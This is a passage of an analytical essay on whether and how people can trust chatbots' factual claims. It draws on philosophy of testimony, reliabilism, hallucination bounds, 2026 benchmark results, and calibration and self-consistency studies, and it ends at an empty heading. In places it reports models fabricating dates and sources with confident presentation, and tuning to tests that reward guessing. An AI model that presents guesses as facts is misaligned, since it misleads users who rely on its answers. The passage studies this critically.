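Butlin and Viebahn think that models with only their initial training fail the first condition. Models that developers have tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, that sources support the answers), may meet it. Graham's account of function suggests the same. But Butlin and Viebahn think these tuned models fail the second condition, so none of the language models they discuss can make assertions.

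A user can press a thumbs-down button, and the developer may use her rating to train a later version. Whether this counts as sanctioning the model depends on whether a sanction has to matter to whoever receives it. But the user needs the model's answers to be right. Sanctions help hearers mainly by making speakers careful, and developers could get some of the same effect by penalising wrong answers in training. So a model could be more accurate than an accountable person without being accountable itself.

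### Freiman's category and a forum's objection

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that the usual theories assume a testifier must have intentions, be someone we can judge as responsible or irresponsible, and be someone we can trust in the full sense, which includes the possibility of betrayal. Chatbots meet none of these conditions. As Sanford Goldberg points out, when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, never the computer.

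Freiman therefore reserves testimony for humans and proposes a separate category, AI-testimony. An output counts as AI-testimony if it has propositional content (it states that something is so), if the system generated and delivered it with no other human directly involved, and if it seems to the hearer like something a person would say. These conditions describe how people come to believe chatbots. When a chatbot makes up a birthday for a local historian, the answer meets all three conditions, so a user can't rely on the category to decide which answers to believe.

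Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, makes a similar complaint about inventing new categories and suggests reasoning about chatbots *as if* they were human testifiers, as scientists reason with models. We could then ask when to defer to a chatbot, as we ask when to defer to an expert, without claiming that it has intentions. The analogy only helps where the two are alike in the relevant respect, and although a chatbot can have a track record as an expert does, it has no career to lose.

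TsviBT (2025) goes further than Freiman in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a LessWrong post arguing that people should not share a model's text as if someone had written it. Readers want authors to stake their reputations on what they assert, so that everyone can keep track of who is usually right. They also want to question authors and trace claims to their original source. Suppose David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. He should find out whether Carol and Bob are both repeating something they heard from Eve. Generated text makes this kind of tracing difficult because it blends many people's claims without attributing them. TsviBT adds that even if models turn out to have minds, their text is still not the testimony of the person who posts it.

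Many replies disputed what the post said about models. One commenter pointed out that models do investigate, since they look things up, run code and correct their own mistakes. Another counts most large models as persons because they pass certain tests, including a test of whether they understand that other people can have false beliefs. Someone else noted that readers can't hold an anonymous author to account either. TsviBT answered that readers can still question the author and may get a reply.

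The most useful reply compared two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which states that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. The number is worth just as much if a model generated it, because anyone can check it, but the accounts would be worthless, because their value depends on someone having been there. The date of a treaty falls between these cases. Nobody alive saw the signing, and a reader could check the date in an archive but probably won't.

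Another reply was that posting generated text as one's own is bad manners regardless of what models are like, because the poster takes responsibility for words she may not have read carefully. The same objection would apply to hiring a ghostwriter, but that was never much of a problem because ghostwriters are expensive.

### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Lackey's best-known case, from her book *Learning from Words* (2008), involves Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She still teaches her fourth-grade class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she thinks her religion should stay out of the classroom. The children believe her and seem to come to know that this is true, even though she does not know it herself.

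Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's statements, not from her beliefs. She calls this the statement view. On the more common belief view, words only express what the speaker believes, according to Philosophy Now's review of the book. If Lackey is right, hearers can learn from Stella as long as she is reliable as a speaker, even if her beliefs are unreliable.

Zimmerman (2008), in a review of *Learning from Words*, accepts that the children learn from Stella but suspects that her beliefs matter to them. If they found out why she rejects the lesson, some of them might start to reject it too, which suggests that they had been assuming she believed it. Zimmerman adds that people like Stella are rare, and that far more speakers care about the truth when forming their beliefs but say whatever suits them. A careful listener therefore has good reason to ask what a speaker really thinks.

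Stella's case seems to fit language models, because her hearers gain knowledge even though she doesn't believe what she says. Lackey doesn't extend the case to them. She holds that we get testimonial beliefs from persons, who have intentions, goals and motives, and that the hearer needs at least some positive reason to believe the speaker. Her argument about statements might still apply to a machine.

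Stella is reliable because her words trace back to people who know. She got them from a textbook whose authors relied on biologists who had studied the fossils, and she has a policy of passing on what the textbook says. For a model, the people who wrote its training text take the place of the biologists, and training takes the place of her policy. When a model dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1494, the answer probably traces back, through many texts, to people who had read the treaty.

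But a model can also make claims that its training sources don't contain. Suppose Stella's textbook had pages missing, and she filled the gaps with plausible dates in the same tone of voice. The children couldn't tell which of her claims came from biologists and which she had made up.

Lackey's own conditions separate the two kinds of sentence. For the children to get knowledge from Stella's statement, it must be reliable and also sensitive, which means that she would not have made it if it were false. A model's claim that Spain and Portugal signed their treaty in 1494 is sensitive, because if they had signed it in 1506, the pages used to train the model would give that year, and so would the model. A model's guess that a local historian was born on 12 March is not sensitive if the model would have produced the same date had she been born in June, as it probably would.

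A chatbot that answers from a passage it has just fetched is closer to Stella reading aloud from the book, although the experiments with altered dates showed that some of its claims may still come from training. A model might also find something that nobody knew before, such as the Collatz counterexample. That claim wouldn't come from experts, as Stella's came from biologists, so anyone who wants to know whether it is true has to do the arithmetic.

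### Whether a company or a professional can fill the gap

Sparrow and Flenady think a person can vouch for a machine if the community accepts that she is in a position to do so. She usually needs some way of telling whether the machine is working properly, and she needs some standing, such as membership of a professional body or a record of sound judgement. She doesn't have to be able to explain how the machine works. But if someone disputes one of its claims, she has to give her reasons for relying on it, because "the machine said so" is only an excuse. They also warn against holding people responsible for outputs they couldn't assess. They think vouching can mask the lack of a speaker who answers for the claim but never remedy it, because the community may later decide that it was wrong to accept the machine's output.

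Butlin and Viebahn's idea of proxy assertion also makes a person answerable for the words. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a letter and sends it under her own name has asserted what it says, and her reader can blame her if it is false. Whether the reader also has evidence for the letter's claims depends on what the sender did to check them before sending it.

A company could accept responsibility too, but one that warns that its chatbot may make mistakes is declining to vouch for any particular answer. Suppose a company instead charges $1 per answer and pays $200 for each error a customer reports. It loses money if more than one answer in 200 leads to a payout, so the offer is evidence that it expects fewer reported errors than that. A customer can infer something from this about the chatbot's answers as a whole, though the company pays nothing for errors that nobody reports. She can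 infer very little about whether a particular answer, such as the date of a minor treaty, is wrong.

A professional who signs a particular claim can do better. Suppose a chatbot gives the date of a minor treaty, and dates like this one are right 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. A historian then signs it. Her signature changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(she signs, if the date is right) / P(she signs, if it is wrong).

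The fraction is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the signature is if the date is right than if it is wrong. If the historian looks up every date in an archive and signs 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 19. Her signature then raises the probability that the date is right from 80% to about 98.7%, or odds of 76 to 1, which is just enough for the user who needed 98% before having a year cut into a monument. If she signs whatever she receives, the ratio is 1, so her signature gives the user someone to sue but leaves the probability at 80%.

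The threat of being sued may make the historian check. If she cares only about money, she will check when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *k*,

where *q* is the chance that the date is wrong, *d* the chance that anyone notices, *L* what an error would cost her and *k* the cost of checking. This assumes that checking would catch the error. With *q* at one in five, *d* at one half and *L* at $1,000, she should be willing to spend up to $100 on checking. If only one error in a hundred comes to light, she should spend no more than $2, which won't pay for a trip to the archive.

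Liability gives someone who signs off on a model's claims the least motive to check the obscure ones, because few people would notice an error. Those are also the claims that models are most likely to make up. A user therefore has reason to ask how she checked the date of a minor treaty before relying on her signature.

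## Trusting the model as an instrument with a track record

People trust a thermometer because thermometers have usually been right, even though a thermometer can't promise anything and nobody blames it for being wrong. A user might trust a chatbot on the same basis, but she would need evidence of how often it is right about the kind of thing she has asked, because a chatbot's accuracy varies far more from one question to the next than a thermometer's does from one reading to the next.

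### Reliable processes and reliable instruments

In 1979, Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, stress that a single success doesn't make a process reliable, and quote Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but we can't expect that if a bad machine made today's by luck.

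Ernest Sosa's account of instrument-based belief is stricter than Goldman's. As Iizuka (2024) explains in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Sosa requires that the instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user have some basis for assuming so, such as having seen it work many times or having heard from others that it does. A user may have heard good things about chatbots, but that won't justify her belief if the chatbot is unreliable on the topic in question, such as birthdays. Sanford Goldberg holds that a testifier has to be responsible for what she says. If he is right, a chatbot can't testify, and the obvious alternative is to treat it as an instrument.

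Freiman and Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so on Sosa's account hardly anyone would be justified in believing a clock. Iizuka answers that people don't believe the exact time a clock shows. Someone who sees 1:55:06 on a clock believes that it is about 1:55, and she is usually right because a clock's errors are mostly small. When a chatbot gets a birthday wrong, the date it gives can be any day of the year, so the user can't allow for error by believing only that the historian was born around 12 March.

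She may still be able to filter out some errors. In Iizuka's simple model, a share *a* of the chatbot's outputs are true, and the user correctly sorts true outputs from false ones with probability *b*. The share of her resulting beliefs that are true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If *a* is 60% and *b* is 90%, about 93% of her beliefs will be true, even though the chatbot is wrong 40% of the time. But if the false dates look just like the true ones, *b* falls to 50% and the share of true beliefs falls back to 60%.

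### Trusting a system that nobody can inspect

Durán and Formanek wrote about computer simulations, which scientists use to predict such things as Arctic temperatures. A simulation runs through far too many steps for anyone to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process like this epistemically opaque, meaning that the person relying on it doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. Durán and Formanek think scientists can be justified in believing the result anyway, if they have external signs that the simulation is reliable. They discuss four:

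- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that several differently built models share;
- a history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

They call this view computational reliabilism. Unlike Goldman, they expect a scientist who relies on a verification procedure to have reasons to think it reliable, though they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Durán has since extended the view from simulations to algorithms in general.

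Some of these signs are not available for a chatbot's answers. Programmers can check a weather simulation against the equations for moving air, but there is no equation for checking the date of a treaty. Robustness analysis would mean asking several models the same question, but they may have learned the same mistakes. Experts can say roughly where models tend to fail. The main evidence therefore has to come from comparing a model's answers with independently established facts, and from its history in use.

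At the UC Irvine conference, John Greco presented four ways to understand how people learn from generative AI. They treat the system as an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent or part of a group agent, and Greco suggested that different technologies may call for different approaches. Ted Mark proposes that a model reports what some authority would say. On this view, a model succeeds if it reports an expert's opinion accurately, even when the expert is wrong, so the user needs to know the expert's record as well as the model's. If the model reported the expert correctly 95% of the time and the expert was right 98% of the time, the user could expect about 93% of the claims to be both accurately reported and true.

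### Which success rate applies

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model is right 92% of the time overall but only 45% of the time on rarely documented facts. If one question in ten is about a rarely documented fact, 1,000 answers would divide like this:

| Kind of fact | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 900 | 875 | 25 |
| Rarely documented | 100 | 45 | 55 |
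| All | 1,000 | 920 | 80 |

A user who asks for the local historian's birthday should use the 45% figure, since she knows that few pages could mention it. For the Treaty of Tordesillas, she should use the rate for well-documented facts, which is about 97%. The overall figure of 92% applies to a question picked at random from the thousand, and her questions rarely are. If she thinks the minor treaty is equally likely to be well or rarely documented, the chance that the answer is right is halfway between the two rates, at about 71%.

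Any claim belongs to many classes, and the model may have a different success rate in each. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Reliabilists face a version of it, the generality problem, because they have to say which process produced the belief. The process could be asking a chatbot, asking this chatbot for a date, or asking this chatbot for the date of a fifteenth-century treaty.

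A narrower class usually fits the claim better but contains fewer tested cases. If the user has checked the model's answers on only 20 obscure treaties and nine were right, its true accuracy on such treaties could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. If she narrows the class to the one question she is asking, the accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and she can't tell which without knowing the answer.

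*Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that evidence of success carries over to new cases when the same causes connect the answers to the facts. This offers some help in choosing a class. Facts that many pages state are a good class because the repetition is part of what makes the model right, while questions asked in the morning are a bad one, even if the model happened to do well on them.

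### Why errors collect on rarely stated facts

Kalai and colleagues tie a model's errors to the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in its training text. This result explains why documentation matters so much. It isn't obvious why facts that appear once should matter, since the model has at least seen them.

Alan Turing devised a method that uses the facts seen only once to estimate how much is still missing. If you read 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone who comes up only once, the method estimates that about 20% of further statements would be about people who haven't come up at all. A person's name or job doesn't reveal her birthday, so a model asked about someone missing from its training text can only guess or decline.

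If *s* is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text, the bound for birthdays is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples and δ again measures miscalibration. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. For a billion examples, the two middle terms together come to about one percentage point. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a well-calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly *s*, so the bound is close to the best such a model can do. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of them, had proved a similar bound without allowing for prompts or for answers of "I don't know".

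The bound doesn't apply to every program. One that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make anything up. Whether a finished chatbot guesses or declines therefore depends largely on its later training, and developers tune models to do well on popular tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten such tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

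### Magnus's five methods

Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots undermine five ordinary ways of deciding whether to believe a source.

- **Authority.** People believe established sources, but Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it has no concern for the truth.
- **Style.** Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. A chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge.
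- **Content.** A reader can reject a claim that is obviously absurd. She can't accept one just because it sounds plausible, since a chatbot may present a guess as if it were a fact.
- **Calibration.** She can check the source on what she already knows, and if it does well, trust it on the rest.
- **Sampling.** She can believe only what several sources agree on. If she is going to consult traditional sources as well, Magnus asks why she should bother with the chatbot.

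"Calibration" here means spot-checking, not the match between confidence and accuracy that machine learning researchers use the word for. Magnus's case against spot-checking is the most important of the five for anyone who relies on a track record. He argues that it would be a coincidence if an ordinary source stopped being reliable exactly where the reader's own knowledge ended, but that a chatbot's good answers on one topic are little indication of how good its next answers will be.

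His example is the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label from the philosophy of science that only a handful of papers use. When he asked ChatGPT about the thesis in 2023, the response was that it had no information. But when he first asked about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, and then how the thesis related to it, ChatGPT produced several paragraphs. In one exchange, it listed the thesis's namesakes as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Its account of inductive risk could be quite good, so a reader who knew that subject and spot-checked ChatGPT on it might also have believed what it wrote about the thesis.

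Kalai and colleagues' result suggests that Magnus is right to worry, but for a different reason. When a chatbot becomes unreliable near the edge of its user's knowledge, this is not a coincidence, because the facts she knows and the facts the model gets right both tend to be ones many people have written about. Her test questions are therefore too easy. Using the table's invented numbers, if 95% of the facts she knows are well documented, the model will get about 95% of her test right. If half of what she then asks about is rarely documented, only about 71% of the answers will be right.

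The same reasoning shows that spot-checking can work. A model's errors follow a pattern, so its success on well-documented treaties is evidence of its accuracy on other well-documented treaties, including ones the user has never heard of. An archivist who knows hundreds of obscure dates could test the model on those and learn how far to trust it on similar ones. She should ask her test questions the same way she plans to ask the real ones, since in Magnus's example the earlier conversation led the model to fabricate an answer it would otherwise have declined to give.

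Some of Magnus's other points have dated. Many chatbots can now search, and they are better at declining to answer. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and career and checked the answers himself. Several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made nothing up. One academic's biography is a small test, but a chatbot from 2023 would probably have invented some of the details. Magnus also thought a single accuracy figure for chatbots would make little sense, because accuracy varies with the model, the topic and the wording, and developers keep changing the models. That is still a good reason to look for figures on particular models and subjects, which now exist.

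### How often the models of 2026 are right

The most useful figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests how much models can recall without searching. The questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining, and the net score runs from −100 to 100. Some questions are public and the rest are private, so comparing scores on the two sets can show whether models have learned the public ones. Across 86 models, the two sets gave almost identical scores.

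Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score was 46, so it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% without a full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Artificial Analysis also reports that Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, and declined or partly answered the rest. These figures imply that it got about 59% of all the questions right and 5% wrong, and left 37% without a full answer.

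A user who has an answer from a model needs to know how often the model is right when it answers. This was about 76% for Claude Fable 5.1 and about 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 knew more, but it was less trustworthy on this test because it guessed more often. A model can also decline to answer too often. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, but its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered many more than 48% of the questions correctly.

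Progress has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. By spring 2026 the top score was 33. The score of 54 came after an October revision, which lowered most scores by removing questions that most models had learned to answer.

These questions are hard, so the figures are probably too low for everyday questions. They may be too high for the historian's birthday, which is far more obscure than most things a lawyer or an engineer needs to know. Artificial Analysis also found in the spring results that models from three companies led in the six fields, so the best model for a legal question may not be the best for a medical one.

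The scoring rule also affects what a good score means. In Kalai and colleagues' formula, taking off one point for an error corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, so a model tuned to this test would do best by answering whenever it was more likely than not to be right. That is better than a test that rewards every guess, but the user who needs 98% confidence before having a year cut into stone would want a model tuned to a much heavier penalty.

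### Pritchard's parachute

Even a very good track record may not be enough for knowledge. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that generative AI is generally reliable but argues that nobody can gain knowledge just by trusting it.

Pritchard distinguishes trusting a person from trusting an object. To deserve the trust we give to people, an informant must at least present what she believes. He thinks Lackey's creationist teacher fails this condition. Her pupils should rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they found out that she didn't believe what she taught. Pritchard thinks generative AI can't believe its own output because it doesn't understand it, so it could deserve only the kind of trust we place in a car or a parachute.

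An object deserves this trust only if it is *safe*, which for Pritchard means that it couldn't easily fail. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is reliable, but nobody should trust it. Knowledge also requires safety. Someone can be almost certain from the odds that her lottery ticket has lost, but she doesn't know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. She can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes great care to print the right numbers.

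Pritchard then argues that generative AI is unsafe. It usually gives true answers because it imitates experts, he says, but it is indifferent to truth and can easily produce something false. As evidence he cites fabricated sources, chatbots that readily withdraw false claims when challenged, and image-reading systems that fail when someone alters a picture in ways people can't see. Nikolaj Pedersen used similar image errors at the UC Irvine conference to argue that many true beliefs based on AI aren't knowledge. Magnus's example is closer to a chatbot's factual claims, since changing the earlier questions was enough to change the answer.

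Pritchard's parachute example supports his distinction between safety and probability less than it seems to. Most people would refuse a parachute that failed once in 100 jumps, however well made it was, because the risk of dying would be too high. He points out that skydivers carry a reserve so that they couldn't easily be left without a working parachute, but a reserve also makes disaster less probable. If each parachute fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, both will fail only once in 10,000 jumps. The lottery is better evidence for the distinction, since winning can be far less probable than a misprint.

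A supply of parachutes could also open 99% of the time in two ways. Every parachute might have Pritchard's flaw and only just open, or 99 in every 100 might be sound and the last sewn shut. In the second case, a skydiver wearing a sound parachute is safe in the sense that *her* parachute couldn't easily fail, although she could easily have picked up the bad one.

Language models seem closer to the second case. Training on a great many pages has made 1494 by far the most probable answer to a question about Tordesillas, and a small change in the wording is unlikely to produce another year. A slightly different question about the historian's birthday, however, might well produce another date. Pritchard could reply that the user holds both beliefs because the chatbot said so, and that this basis could easily have led her into error. But he lets a newspaper reader rely on the lottery results because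 of the care that goes into them, however unreliable the paper's gossip column is. If lottery results can count as a separate source, so can a chatbot's answers about well-documented dates.

A newspaper reader can see which page she is on, though, while a chatbot's user has to judge from her question how well documented the answer is. If the user judges this well, she may be able to know that the treaty dates from 1494 because the chatbot said so. Pritchard's argument is much stronger when the user believes whatever the chatbot tells her.

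Even if the argument rules out knowledge, a user's belief can still be justified. Pritchard grants that generative AI as a whole is usually right, which is enough for justification on a process reliabilist view. Philosophers disagree about whether someone may flatly believe that her lottery ticket has lost, but she is surely justified in being almost certain of it. Similarly, a user with good evidence that a chatbot is right about 97% of well-documented dates is justified in being about 97% confident that its answer of 1494 is correct.

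Pritchard thinks we would be appalled if a friend tore up our lottery ticket because of the long odds, and he takes this to show that the friend didn't know it had lost. We can explain our reaction with the earlier rule for acting on a claim, without appealing to knowledge. Tearing up a ticket gains nothing even if it has lost, so no probability that it lost is high enough to make tearing it up worthwhile.

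Pritchard ends by allowing that later kinds of AI might be safe, and that people can already gain knowledge with generative AI if they look out for errors and add independent support. Such support would help most with the historian's birthday, because a model that is right 45% of the time on rarely documented facts isn't reliable about them. A user who has only the model's answer for the date lacks justification as well as knowledge.

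## What the model's own confidence and consistency show

A chatbot's track record gives its user the same probability for every claim of a given kind. If the chatbot dates half of all minor treaties correctly, she still doesn't know whether a particular date is correct. She can ask the chatbot how sure it is, or repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can also read numbers inside the model. All these signals come from the system that made the claim, so a mistake in the claim may affect them too.

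### How to measure a model's confidence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) describe three common methods of estimating a model's confidence, using the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* as an example.

The first uses token probabilities. A model generates text by giving every possible next word a probability and drawing one. Researchers can enter "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and read off the probability of "True". This is the probability of a word, though, and the same claim can be worded in many ways.

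The second method, which anyone can use, is to ask the model how confident it is. The model generates its reply by random sampling, as it does all its text, so the reply may be 75% once and 90% the next time.

The third method is to ask the same question many times. If the model names Fincher in 95 of 100 attempts, its self-consistency on that question is 95%. This figure depends partly on a setting called temperature. The model gives each word *k* a score *x*ₖ and converts the scores into probabilities:

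*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ/*T*) / Σ exp(*x*ᵢ/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. If two answers have scores one point apart, the better one comes up 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.2. The model has learned nothing in between, but it looks much surer.

Counting answers is harder when they are whole sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is then

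*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0. If six put the local historian's birthday on 12 March and four on 3 June, the entropy is 0.97, and ten different dates give 3.3.

A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 50%. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 79%, against about 70% for the best alternative. But it can also flag correct answers. One model dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 in some answers and only to 1998 in others. The method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

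A fourth kind of signal comes from activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers record them for answers they have marked right or wrong, then train a small program called a probe to predict from the activations whether an answer is right.

Keeling and Street doubt that these methods reliably measure a model's degree of belief, and think it is still unclear whether models have degrees of belief at all. A user doesn't need to settle either question if the methods give higher numbers for true claims than for false ones.

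### Calibration, with ten claims

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Suppose three models each make ten claims, and each gets eight right.

| Stated confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0 points | 0.16 |
| 98% for all ten | +18 points | 0.19 |
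| 95% for the eight true claims, 20% for the two false ones | 0 points | 0.01 |

The first model is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the two false claims. The second is overconfident. The third appears well calibrated, as far as ten claims can show, and its confidence also separates the true claims from the false ones.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the probability the model states for each claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A model can't improve its expected score by stating a probability other than its best estimate.

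Ten claims are too few to establish calibration. If only half of the claims a model makes with 80% confidence are true, a random sample of ten will still contain eight or more true ones about one time in eighteen.

### Stated confidence in the models of 2026

Some current models state their confidence quite well. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, had the worst score, 0.367.

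A quarter of the questions had answers that no model could have looked up or worked out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models mostly stated 25% confidence on these, which is right for a guess among four options. That is encouraging for anyone who asks a chatbot for an obscure birthday, but these questions supplied the options and asked for a probability, while a chatbot's user usually gets only a date.

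Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were marked correct. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated. Where it stated at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were marked correct. Sánchez, who works for an AI company, later found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers for their wording, so the test probably exaggerates GPT-5.6-sol's overconfidence.

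*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models improved on their predecessors. When they judged whether a text was faithful to its source, their stated confidence matched the accuracy of their verdicts more closely. Small models lag well behind. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

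### Ding's audit of self-consistency

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether a model's giving the same answer repeatedly predicts that the answer is right. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course ran three sizes of GPT-4.1, asking each question 50 times, and collected 265,000 answers to 394 questions. Some were graduate-level science questions with four options, and the rest were competition mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

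For each question, Ding compared the share of answers that matched the most common answer with whether that answer was correct. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models, prompts and subjects. It would be 0 if they were unrelated, and it can't exceed 1. So agreement was always evidence of correctness, but often weak evidence.

The link between consistency and accuracy was weakest for the full-size GPT-4.1. On the science questions, the model agreed with itself 89% of the time on average, more than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But its most common answer was right only 48% of the time, against 52% for mini. It reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. A user who trusted its answer in all those cases would have been right about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four options at random.

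Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and both models tested chose option D too rarely, regardless of which option was correct. With so few questions, the size of the fall is uncertain. A few of the questions also seem to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make a model look confidently wrong when it was right.

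GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the audit left out models trained to reason at length before answering. Ding also ran a smaller, exploratory check on Claude models, asking 48 of the science questions ten times each:

| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement that it got wrong | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 0.44 |

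Opus 4.7 was the largest of the three models and gave the most consistent answers, but Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate, and its consistency was a better guide to whether an answer was correct. Ding couldn't control the temperature of the Claude models, and the margins of error are wide with 48 questions. Still, the pattern resembles the one for GPT-4.1. On the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, compared with about five expected by chance.

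Ding also tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 science questions. Self-consistency had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model assigned to "True". These differences are too small, for a sample of this size, to show that any of the three is best.

### What repetition can and cannot expose

Suppose a witness misread a car's number plate. If a detective asks her for the number fifty times, she will give the same wrong answer each time, because every answer comes from the same glance. If she never saw the plate and is making up a number each time, she will probably contradict herself within a few answers.

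Language models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer and sometimes give different wrong answers to the same question. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) asked four small models each question three times. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" all three times, but he is a footballer. When asked who composed "The Mission", it answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, but the composer was Ennio Morricone. Repeated wrong answers made up between 16% and 77% of errors, depending on the model and question set.

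Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch errors that change when a model answers the same question again, which they call confabulations. They warn that it doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception and always repeats it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that semantic entropy scored 82% to 92% at detecting errors that varied, but only 36% to 54% on errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra attempts. Some of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing because the repeated errors were more consistent than many of the right answers. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones.

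Repeating the question more often doesn't solve this. With enough repeats, a user can find out whether an answer is stable, but how strongly stability supports the answer depends on the likelihood ratio, as with the historian's signature. Here, that ratio is how much more often right answers are stable than wrong ones.

Suppose a model is right about 45% of rarely documented facts, and 90% of its right answers are stable. If 20% of its wrong answers are also stable, finding that an answer is stable raises its probability of being right from 45% to 79%. If 65% of its wrong answers are stable, the probability rises only to 53%, and asking the question another fifty times would not change either figure.

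Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without reasoning first, and collected about 75,000 answers from these and other models. In all ten comparisons, switching reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, that chance rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, but when they are wrong, a user is less likely to notice by asking again.

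Asking a model the same question repeatedly is most useful for catching claims it makes up afresh each time. When Kalai and colleagues asked for a birthday three times, they got three different dates, so at least two were wrong. Two random dates would match only about once in 365 tries. But a model may favour one date for no good reason, and then it could give the same wrong birthday every time.

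### The reliance certificate

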